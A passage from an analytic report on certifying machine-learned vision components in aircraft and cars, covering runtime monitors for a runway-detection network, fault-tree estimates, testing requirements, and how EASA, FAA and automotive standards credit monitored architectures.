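| Detector's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48 percent of the wrong outputs, but they rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught 41 percent of the wrong outputs, so most of the apparent safety gain came from using the detector less often. Outputs that passed all three monitors were still wrong more than one time in six.

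These figures somewhat understate the monitors' performance. An ODD monitor is supposed to reject an image taken outside the approved conditions, even if the detector is right. Dario and colleagues also chose a simple method for spotting unusual images, to illustrate the principle. Still, they conclude that the monitors make the function unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

They then degraded the test images with noise, blur, fog and brightness changes, and applied the second and third monitors. With medium defocus blur, the detector was wrong on 42 percent of images. The monitors caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. With medium "frosted" blur, the detector was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the monitors missed 71 percent of the errors. The monitors rejected a third of the images, and rejecting a third at random would have caught slightly more errors.

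### Looking inside the network

Valentin and colleagues tried a more selective monitor, which checks whether a network has detected the features it needs to locate a runway. Their network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. They expressed each description as a combination of 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way in images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and otherwise as style, such as haze or color. The part of the network that calculates the runway's corner positions gave almost all its weight to content patterns. This is some evidence that the network relies on the runway rather than on accidental features of the images.

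The monitor uses 34 of the 512 patterns to decide whether the network has recognized enough of the scene. On an artificial data set, its AUROC was 0.96, meaning that it ranked an image unsuitable for the network as more suspicious than a suitable one 96 percent of the time.

An AUROC of 0.96 can still mean many false alarms. If the monitor's scores for suitable and unsuitable images follow normal distributions with the same spread, it would have to reject 44 percent of suitable images to catch 99 percent of unsuitable ones. Under the same assumption, it would catch 56 percent of unsuitable images if it could reject only 1 percent of suitable ones. The real scores may follow other distributions, but a monitor for a critical function needs far better separation than an AUROC of 0.96 indicates.

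### Would a good enough check make the network unnecessary?

A different objection to monitors that use no ML is that, if a conventional sensor is good enough to check the network, the aircraft could apparently use that sensor instead of the network.

This is correct in some cases. Suppose a landing system becomes dangerous if its position is wrong by more than H, and the network's error is normally at most a. A conventional sensor, whose error is never more than m, checks the network and raises an alarm when the two positions differ by more than T. To catch every dangerous error, T can be no more than H − m. To avoid false alarms in normal operation, T must be at least a + m. Both conditions can hold only if

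m ≤ (H − a) / 2.

If H is 20 meters and a is 2 meters, the sensor's error can never exceed 9 meters. A sensor that accurate could guide the aircraft safely by itself, and the network would only make the guidance more precise.

The objection is weaker when the check can be coarser than the function. A car driving through a city has to recognize cyclists, predict where they will go and choose a route around them. An emergency brake only has to detect that something solid is in the way, which a radar might do reliably. The geometric check on runway corners is also simpler than the network's task, and it uses the runway's known dimensions instead of a second position sensor.

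A conventional sensor can be useful even if it is too unreliable to use alone. The calculation above applies only if the sensor never exceeds its error limit. If a satellite receiver and a camera network each give a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 approaches, neither is good enough for a critical function, but the receiver can catch many of the network's errors as long as the two rarely fail together.

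A coarse check can cause unnecessary braking. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system recognizes a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To avoid such interventions, the main system may have to drive more cautiously. Emergency braking also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. They consider the counterargument that a guard does not need to recognize each category, because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. Someone would still have to show that the guard chooses correctly between the two.

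The monitor needs a more accurate position as a landing aircraft gets closer to the runway. Dario and colleagues' ODD monitor allows the aircraft to be up to 4 degrees to either side of the approach path. Three nautical miles from the runway, that is about 390 meters, so a rough position is enough for the check. At about 150 meters, the closest distance they consider, the limit is only 10 meters, so the monitor needs a position almost as accurate as the one the vision system is supposed to provide.

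## How far do all the measures together get in a worked example?

Suppose an airliner lands automatically using a camera. A network finds the runway in the images and calculates the aircraft's position, which the autopilot uses to steer to touchdown. Three computers each run a copy of the network, and a conventional program checks the result. If the check fails, the autopilot climbs away. Each flight lasts an hour and has one approach, so a probability per approach is also a rate per flight hour. All figures for this system are illustrative.

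### The fault tree

A fault tree works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In this example, the accident is a landing guided by a hazardously wrong position. Where any one of several events is enough, engineers add their probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. Where several events must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the events are independent.

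| Cause | Calculation | Probability per approach |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three computers fail | Figure for triple redundancy | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The code contains a mistake | No rate entered for assured software | 0 |
| The network is wrong and the check misses it | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | 1.003 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is about 100 times the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹. Hardware failures contribute 0.3 percent of it, so better computers would hardly help.

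By the rule of three, 30,000 independent approaches without an error could support the figure of 10⁻⁴ for the network. The check's miss rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption. The tree also assumes that climbing away always works, even after a false alarm.

### When one condition affects both the network and the check

Multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ is correct only if the check works as well when the network is wrong as it does at other times. The tree needs the conditional probability that the check accepts a wrong position given that the network has produced one.

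Suppose the check looks for the runway's outline in the same camera image. When a low sun shines on wet ground, a parallel taxiway may have clearer edges than the runway. The network may then report the taxiway as the runway, and the check may find matching lines there. If all the network's errors arise in this condition and the check misses one in ten of them, the probability of an accident is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁵ per approach, which is 10,000 times the limit.

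Perhaps only a share w of the network's errors arise in the low sun, and the check still misses one in 1,000 of the others. Its overall miss rate is then

0.1w + 0.001(1 − w).

If w is 10 percent, the accident probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If w is 1 percent, it is still 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the figure in the table. Even if the check were perfect in every other condition, the system could meet the limit only if at most one network error in 10,000 occurred in low sun. This is unlikely, because a network makes most of its errors in difficult conditions.

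### Where the measurement problem returns

To meet the limit, the check may miss no more than about one network error in 100,000 (the exact figure is one in 143,000, because hardware failures use up part of the limit). To support a miss rate of one in 100,000, the check must catch every one of 300,000 independent network errors. The network makes one error in 10,000 approaches, so collecting that many errors in normal operation would take about three billion approaches.

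A better network does not shorten the test. Let p be the probability that the network is wrong and m the probability that the check misses the error. The test needs 3/m network errors, and each takes 1/p approaches to appear, so the total number of approaches is

3 / (m × p).

The product m × p is the accident probability. If the network makes a tenth as many errors, the check can miss ten times the share of them at the same accident probability. Testing the check then requires a tenth as many network errors, but each error takes ten times as long to appear. Dividing the system into a network and a check therefore does not reduce the testing needed as long as the evidence about the check comes from natural network errors.

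The same problem affects the more modest miss rate in the table, one in 1,000. Supporting it requires 3,000 network errors, and collecting those would take 30 million approaches. The 30,000 approaches that support the network's own figure do not help, because a test without network errors cannot show how often the check misses them.

Test crews could seek out difficult conditions. If the network were wrong on one low-sun approach in 100, crews would collect 300,000 errors in 30 million such approaches, but flying them would still take a fleet of 1,000 airplanes ten years.

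### Injecting errors

Engineers can inject errors by degrading the images until the network's output is wrong, or by altering the output directly. At ten errors a second, a computer would run 300,000 through the check in a little over eight hours. But the result applies to real operation only if the injected errors resemble real ones.

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on runway images degraded at three strengths. The table, calculated from their results, shows the share of the detector's errors that were missed by both the monitor for unusual images and the monitor for the detector's internal values.

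| Degradation | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| Defocus blur | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Fog | 52% | 19% | 3% |
| Frosted blur | 68% | 71% | 25% |
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An engineer who injected only heavy fog would estimate a miss rate of 3 percent, but the rate in light fog is 17 times as high. Heavy degradation is easy to notice, and the two monitors rejected 96 percent of all images in heavy fog. On the original images, they missed 65 percent of the detector's errors. Thirteen of the 15 degradations produced errors that were easier to catch than those on the original images. A conventional check might be less sensitive to the type of error than these mostly statistical monitors, but engineers would have to show that.

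*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* instead tested the geometric check by moving runway corners in the network's output, but it gives no miss rate. Even if the check had caught the altered output for all 1,261 validation images, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.24 percent, 240 times too high for the landing example. That bound would also apply only to errors like the moved corners. If one real error in 100 were of the correlated kind that the check cannot detect, its overall miss rate would be at least 1 percent.

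To claim a miss rate of one in 100,000, engineers therefore have to show that almost no real errors are of a kind they forgot to inject. Showing this by counting alone would take 300,000 real errors, and injection was supposed to make collecting that many unnecessary. A weaker claim, such as a miss rate of one in ten, is realistic because 30 real errors would be enough to confirm the injected results.

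### From a safety target to a network's error rate

The landing example starts with an assumed error rate for the network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction and derives the permitted error rate from a safety target. Pai's example is a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The crew should see the sign anyway, so a malfunction of the alert is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The derivation has five steps:

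1. A fault tree divides the limit among the parts of the system and allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the ML component misses.
2. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, assuming that a flight lasts four hours and passes two such signs.
3. The network gets 12 images in which to find the sign. This number depends on, among other things, a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a detection distance of up to 85 meters.
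4. A conventional program confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images. The system therefore misses a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more.
5. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance of seven or more misses:

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

The result reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore be part of a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. In a 2024 assessment of the same system, Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed the network to miss 19 percent of images and required five detections to confirm a sign. Those values give 4 × 10⁻⁴ in Pai's formula, twice the target.

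As in the landing example, Pai's fault tree includes a probability of failure for the network but none for mistakes in conventional software. Including the network departs from recommended practice, which is to give probabilities only for hardware failures. Pai justifies this by treating the network's failure probability as the share of incorrect outputs over a long series of random inputs.

Nearly all the improvement from one in ten to one in 5,000 comes from assuming that the images are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, but argues that engineers may still use the formula to set requirements, as long as they verify those requirements with realistic, correlated images.

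The requirement for single images is weak protection by itself. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images, perhaps because those signs are dirty, and finds every other sign in every image. It still misses exactly 10 percent of images, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. The formula would be dangerously permissive for a catastrophic function, because with the same rule of six detections out of 12, a network that missed 2 percent of images would appear to meet 10⁻⁹ per encounter.

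Pai asks for about 26,400 independent samples, which would bound the network's error rate for single images. Engineers should also test the requirement for whole encounters. By the rule of three, 15,000 independent encounters without a missed sign would support a miss rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, and would need no assumption about successive images. Testing that many encounters is feasible, mainly because the function is minor. The requirements also leave out false alarms, which Pai concedes makes them too optimistic.

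### An underwater robot without a numerical target

Dong and colleagues also derive requirements from the system down, for a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines. They first consider what would happen if data passed between the robot's parts were wrong, late or missing. For example, if the network misclassifies an object, the robot may plan a bad path and come too close to the equipment. Each chain of events becomes a branch of a fault tree. Engineers can then adjust the component failure probabilities until the risk at the top of the tree is tolerable.

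Dong and colleagues do not specify a tolerable level of risk in the case study. They would like to compare the robot with human divers and remote operators, but they lack data on how well people do this work. The fault tree therefore yields no numerical requirement for the network.

Their method for estimating the network's actual error rate divides the possible inputs into small cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, the overall error rate is

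λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

To measure λᵢ, engineers need the correct label for the cell, but most cells contain no labeled data. For these, the method uses the label that the network predicts most often. A cell in which the network is consistently wrong then counts as free of errors. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption where the network performs very badly, and suggest that people could label more of the data. The landing example depends on such consistent errors, because they last long enough to steer an aircraft.

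In a demonstration with points in a square, the method divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated an error rate of 0.49 percent, compared with 1.8 percent on the test set. Camera images would need far too many cells. For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues estimated how often similar images occur by compressing each image to eight numbers. They then evaluated only a random sample of cells. They treat the uncertainty in the frequency estimate as negligible, which may be acceptable when comparing two networks but not for a claim near 10⁻⁹.

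### When the combined measures are enough

The landing system does much better if its failure is less severe. In the table below, the network is still wrong on one approach in 10,000.

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Highest miss rate for the check | Natural network errors needed to support it | Approaches needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | No check needed | None | None |
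| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 | 30 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

For a major failure condition, the design is good enough even if a low sun affects both the network and the check. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes could gather the evidence in about five weeks by making 300,000 approaches with the system running in the background while the crews landed by other means. For a hazardous condition, the design only just meets the limit, and any weakness shared by the network and the check would put it over.

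An *alert pilot* adds another check. If the pilot overlooked only one in 100 of the wrong positions that the program missed, the accident probability would fall from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. But the pilot looks at the same runway in the same light. If the low sun affects the network and the program, and the pilot then overlooks half of the remaining errors, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Simulator trials could support the figure of one in 100 if pilots noticed all of 300 independent errors, although pilots in a simulator may be more watchful than pilots who have just seen thousands of correct landings. Pai instead uses the crew to lower the severity of the failure. An applicant who does this should not count the crew again in the fault tree.

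The gain is even larger for a *rarely used function*. Suppose the system lands the aircraft only if both pilots are incapacitated, which happens once in a million flight hours. Without any check, the probability that the system is needed and the network is wrong is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The 30,000 error-free approaches would be enough evidence about the network. This works only if the emergency is unrelated to the conditions in which the network tends to be wrong. If crews also used the system once in a million hours because fog had closed every other airport, a network that was wrong on one foggy approach in 100 would cause 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. Engineers would also have to ensure that the system did not take over from a healthy crew.

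With a *strong physical check*, the system could meet the catastrophic limit in everyday use. Suppose the check compares the network's position with that of a radio receiver, whose errors do not depend on sunlight or the runway's appearance. If the receiver gives a badly wrong position on one approach in a million, the network and the receiver are both wrong on one approach in ten billion. Adding the hardware failures brings the total to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

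The evidence is also much easier to collect, because every approach tests the receiver, whether or not the network is wrong. Three million approaches without a receiver error would support the figure, and the fleet would make them in a year. Engineers would still need a physical argument that the receiver's errors are independent of the network's, since counting joint errors would again take billions of approaches. A receiver that accurate and reliable could also guide the landing almost as well without the network.

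## How much credit do certification rules give for architecture?

In the landing example, a system can meet the catastrophic limit even if its network is wrong on one approach in 10,000, provided an independent radio receiver checks the network. That calculation does not determine how much assurance work the network needs. A designer would like to develop the receiver to Level A and the network to a lower level. Aviation practice allows this for conventional equipment, but regulators have been slow to extend it to ML.

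### How independent parts share the burden

Under ARP4754, engineers give each function a functional development assurance level (FDAL), based on the worst failure condition it can contribute to. They then give each software or hardware item an item development assurance level (IDAL), based on the functions it supports. A function that could cause a catastrophe by itself gets Level A, and so does the item that performs it.

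Engineers have more freedom when a catastrophe would take errors in two or more parts at once. ARP4754 calls these parts "members" and offers two options for a catastrophic failure condition:

- One member is at Level A. The others are at the level that their own individual effects require, but no lower than C.
- Two members are at Level B. Any others follow the same rule as in the first option.

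Fenn and colleagues describe typical uses of the first option under the 2010 edition, ARP4754A. A simple monitor can be at Level A while the complex function it checks is at Level C, if losing the function matters less than a wrong output. Or a primary function can be at Level A and its backup at Level C. They suggest that designers could reverse this second arrangement for ML, with a learned primary function at Level C and a conventional backup at Level A.

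Similar options exist for less severe conditions. For a major failure condition, two independent members at Level D can replace one at Level C. Dmitriev and colleagues used this option to build a Level C sign reader from two Level D networks.

All these options require independence, and ARP4754 distinguishes two kinds. Two functions are independent if they work from different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to cause errors in both. Two items are independent if their development differs enough to make a shared design or coding mistake unlikely. A radio receiver and a camera network can have both kinds. Two runway-detection networks developed from the same requirements can have only item independence, and shared training data would make even that doubtful.

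This part of the method does not use probabilities. A member at Level C is more likely than one at Level A to contain an undetected mistake, but a catastrophe also requires a mistake in the other member that takes effect at the same time. If one member is a network, it is already known that it will sometimes be wrong, so the safety argument depends on the other member and on how often the two fail together.

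A Level C label is also a poor guide to how often a network is wrong, because networks with different error rates could satisfy the same Level C software objectives. Suppose a network produces hazardous outputs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure condition. A Level A monitor could miss one in 10,000 of them and still keep the system within 10⁻⁹ per hour. The landing network is wrong ten times as often, so its monitor could miss only one in 100,000.

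### What EASA's limits say

EASA published its limits in March 2024 in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Concept Paper Issue 02), which is guidance for early applicants and not yet a regulation. EASA tells applicants to assign levels using ARP4754B, the current edition of the industry guideline. However, it will initially accept only applications whose "AI/ML constituents" contain no items at IDAL A or B, and it says that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A similar restriction excludes the strictest software assurance levels for air traffic services, which have their own scales.

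The effect depends on what counts as a constituent. The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines a constituent as a bounded collection of hardware and software items, at least one of which contains an ML model. It sits between the system and the individual item, and is roughly what "ML component" means here. EASA wants applicants to assign levels down to the ML component. Different ML components in a system may have different levels, but within each one, the applicant may not argue that one item deserves a lower level because another item protects against its errors.

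EASA's text therefore does not rule out the designer's preferred arrangement, in which a conventional Level A monitor sits outside the ML component and the component gets Level C under the normal rules. Every item inside the component would then have to meet Level C in full. The table applies this reading to several designs.

| Design | Levels | Does it fit EASA's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, catastrophic condition | A | No |
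| Two different networks, catastrophic condition | B and B | No |
| Network and conventional monitor in one ML component, catastrophic condition | C and A | No, because the component contains a Level A item |
| Network in an ML component, conventional monitor outside it, catastrophic condition | C and A | Apparently yes |
| Two networks in one ML component, major condition | D and D | No, because this lowers levels inside the component |
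| Two networks in separate ML components, major condition | D and D | Apparently yes, if they are independent |

Whether the monitor is part of the component depends partly on where the applicant draws the boundary. Two applicants could submit the same equipment with different diagrams and get different answers, which is a weakness in the rule.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, describe the restriction more broadly. They say that EASA allows no reduction simply because an ML component is part of a larger system, and that the component must meet its assigned level with full rigor. The requirement for full rigor agrees with EASA's text, but the statement about reductions could mean that EASA also allows none for a monitor outside the component, which EASA does not say. An applicant with a monitored design would have to settle this with EASA during certification.

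EASA says it set its limits because it has little operational experience with its own guidance and because there is still no accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It promises to revisit the limits as experience grows.

### Using a monitor to make up for missing evidence

EASA also gives architecture a kind of credit that leaves the assurance level unchanged. Applicants who cannot meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability (showing people how a model reached its output) can make up for part of the missing evidence with what EASA calls safety risk mitigation. EASA's main example is a monitor that checks the ML component's output and can disconnect the component and switch to a traditional backup. Another is a switch that lets the user turn the function off.

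This could help developers who cannot compute a useful generalization bound for a landing network. They could keep the network at Level C, state which objective they have not fully met, and add a conventional check to cover the remaining risk. EASA expects applicants to need such protection more often as the function becomes more critical and the system more autonomous. The protection may need to be independent of the ML component.

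Mitigation cannot replace the safety assessment or information security work. For example, a developer who adds a monitor still has to analyze what happens when the network misplaces the runway, because that analysis determines what the monitor has to catch. EASA asks only that the mitigation be "commensurate with the residual risk/unknown" and does not say how much missing evidence a given monitor can offset, so applicants and certification staff have to judge each case.

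EASA is stricter about redundancy. If an applicant duplicates a function to make it more reliable, EASA wants proof that the duplication helps, such as a check that the supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. At the highest levels, that check would need billions of cases.

Applicants can also get numerical credit for architecture. In an example procedure from EASA, they convert the network's test results into a probability for each way it can fail, add a margin for new data, and then work out how later processing changes those probabilities. Pai's rule that a sign counts only after six detections in 12 images is an example of such processing. EASA cautions that the error figures are averages and accepts that relating them to a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

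### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not drawn a comparable line in general guidance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize it, the agency's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for working within existing processes and starting with narrow functions of low criticality, such as Level D advice to pilots. Initial approvals will cover only frozen models. The FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations as good places to gain experience before more demanding uses.

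The FAA and applicants handle novel questions through issue papers, which record an agreed way to comply for a particular project. Collins used an issue paper for its cruising-altitude network. The agreed means of compliance applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network received no reduction in its assurance requirements for being only part of a larger piece of software, which they take as a sign of the FAA's caution. The function was already at Level D, and the only lower level, E, has no objectives, so a reduction would have meant accepting a novel technology with no assurance evidence. The case therefore provides little evidence about monitored designs, and it did not test whether a network beside a Level A monitor could be at Level C.

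The FAA's objection that the draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, puts process ahead of evidence about the installed model may matter more for architecture. The agency has listed six characteristics for applicants to turn into requirements:

- how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- the expected error of its predictions;
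- the statistical confidence in its output;
- its sensitivity to changes in the input;
- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

A development assurance level describes how rigorous the development process was, so lowering it removes some development tasks. Evidence about the model would allow a different kind of credit, in which a monitor raises the network's allowable error rate. Pai's sign detector shows how this could work, since later processing allows the network to miss one image in ten. The credit would depend on measured performance and the correlation between errors, rather than on a choice between two fixed combinations of assurance levels.

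### Where the new rules stood in September 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules under task RMT.0742 and published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and should maintain the current level of safety. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

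On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 02 was limited to systems that assist people or work alongside them. If the user is absent, the architecture cannot rely on a pilot to catch errors the monitor misses.

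The notice of Proposed Issue 03 mentions no change to the limit on Levels A and B, and neither does *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, which EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

The joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition in mid-2026. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, still lists it as in development, with a target of December 2026, and Christensen and colleagues also call it forthcoming. The planned first edition covers only IDAL C and D, because the working group could not agree on initial guidance for A and B. It also covers only frozen models trained on labeled examples.

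Publishing the standard would not guarantee that the FAA and EASA accept it. The FAA wants more evidence about the model, while EASA wants the standard to cover both aircraft and air traffic management and to be ready in time for its own rulemaking.

The first approvals have also been delayed. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for features that existing rules do not cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names a runway overrun warning system as the likely first candidate, followed by a system that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI program manager said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026.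 EASA's September paper lists the agency's recent AI work but mentions no completed approval. Both candidates give information to a crew that can also look out of the window, so approving them would not show how EASA treats a network that controls the aircraft.

### How road-vehicle standards divide the work

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, has a similar system of automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). They run from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

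Through ASIL decomposition, engineers can replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become:

- one at C and one at A;
- two at B;
- one at D and one at QM.

The combinations look like addition, with QM counting as 0 and D as 4. As in aviation, however, no probability calculation lies behind them.

The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself. Engineers must analyze dependent failures to show that no common cause can defeat both elements and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Identical copies do not normally count as protection against systematic faults. If one element performs the function and the other checks it, the checking element should get the higher ASIL. Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures, so the whole design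 must still meet the ASIL D target. One suggested value for that target is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

On paper, the automotive rules are more permissive toward ML than the aviation rules. A network developed under ordinary quality management could drive a car that also has an emergency brake developed to ASIL D, whereas ARP4754 would require at least Level C for the network in a comparable catastrophic case. But the brake would then have to prevent the accident on its own. If that requires recognizing pedestrians, the developer has to solve the perception problem in the part with the strictest requirements.

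Decomposition also covers only faults. A camera can miss a pedestrian in low sun without having a fault, and ISO 21448 covers such cases. Under that standard, engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They look for triggering conditions, such as glare, then improve the function or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is to make hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, acceptably rare.

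ISO 21448 has no integrity levels, so it has no table of permitted combinations. A second sensor earns credit only to the extent that the developer can show it reduces the remaining risk. For a car with a camera and a radar, the developer would check under ISO 26262 whether one electrical fault could disable both sensors, and under ISO 21448 whether the same scene could cause both to make errors. A design can pass the first check and fail the second. Aviation's levels separate these two questions less clearly, which makes it easier to assume that independently developed components make independent errors.

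ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI, data, design measures, testing and monitoring in service, and calls for a safety argument that combines the evidence. It gives developers a more detailed way to justify including a network in a design, but they must still show that the design's protections work.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, relies on such an argument throughout. Developers must make a structured case that the product is acceptably safe, and independent assessors examine it. The standard lists many specific hazards and weaknesses to consider but does not prescribe an architecture. A monitored network can therefore get as much credit as the evidence supports, but the result depends heavily on the assessor. Bezzecchi and colleagues list UL 4600 among the sources for ED-324/ARP6983.

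In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and follow these standards voluntarily. They can decide that a monitor justifies less assurance for a network without the prior agreement that an airliner manufacturer would need from the FAA or EASA.

### Should a monitored network get more credit?

The argument for giving architecture more credit is that assurance levels exist to protect safety. If a conventional Level A monitor can keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, extra assurance for the network mostly improves availability. ASTM's standard for run-time assurance follows this reasoning, and a geofence on a drone is a good example.

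EASA itself accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that approved aviation organizations use. In its September paper, EASA says that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, and that assurance should be proportionate to reliance on the system. A runtime monitor also verifies outputs independently, though rarely in full. A monitor in flight may have less than a second to check an output, while an engineer checking a tool's output usually has hours and can ask for help.

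The Safety Nets that Christensen and colleagues tested are a harder case for the present rules. They cite an earlier certification argument in which the table of correct advice serves as the specification, so comparing every output with it amounts to exhaustive testing against the requirements. They say the method exceeds EASA's requirements, and it does go beyond statistical bounds, at least at the table's grid points. But if the function needed Level A or B, EASA's limit would still exclude the network, however thorough the comparison. The options in ARP4754 would not help either, because where the network's advice is used, no second member checks it in flight. Engineers checked it beforehand. A rule that gives credit for exhaustive verification would suit this design better than one that gives credit for architecture.

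Bezzecchi and colleagues argue on economic grounds that if American and European requirements stay different, manufacturers may have to certify the same function twice, and some useful functions may never reach aircraft. Their examples include finding casualties in poor conditions and warning helicopter crews of unforeseen obstacles. They call for a common standard, joint trial projects and mutual recognition of approvals under the existing agreement between the United States and the European Union, without asking for looser limits. In the meantime, they advise companies to build modular ML components that can satisfy the stricter authority.

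The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is wary of any relaxation of certification rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the association objecting to treating the label "AI" as a reason for less control or understanding.

The FAA's guidance on latent failures gives a more specific reason for caution. Once a monitor has failed unnoticed, the remaining failures should occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours, but the landing network is wrong ten times as often. An applicant might argue that a functional insufficiency is not a "failure" in the FAA's sense, since the network is working as built. That argument would satisfy the definition, but the risk to passengers would be the same. If assessors reject it, even an excellent monitor cannot make up for a network that is wrong more than once in 100,000 hours, unless the system detects the monitor's own failures.

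The single-failure rule could be even stricter. If the network always makes an error when the sun is low over wet ground, and the airplane may land in those conditions, then losing the monitor is the only failure needed to cause an accident.

These objections apply mainly to perception, where the monitor's coverage is uncertain. For a geofence or a similarly simple check, EASA could clarify that a Level A monitor outside the ML component allows the component to be at Level C. This would be a small change, because EASA's present wording already seems to permit it.

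Experience with less critical systems could support more credit if airplanes recorded every network error and whether the monitor caught it. In the landing example, a fleet of 1,000 airplanes could supply enough evidence in ten years of service for a hazardous failure condition, but not for a catastrophic one.
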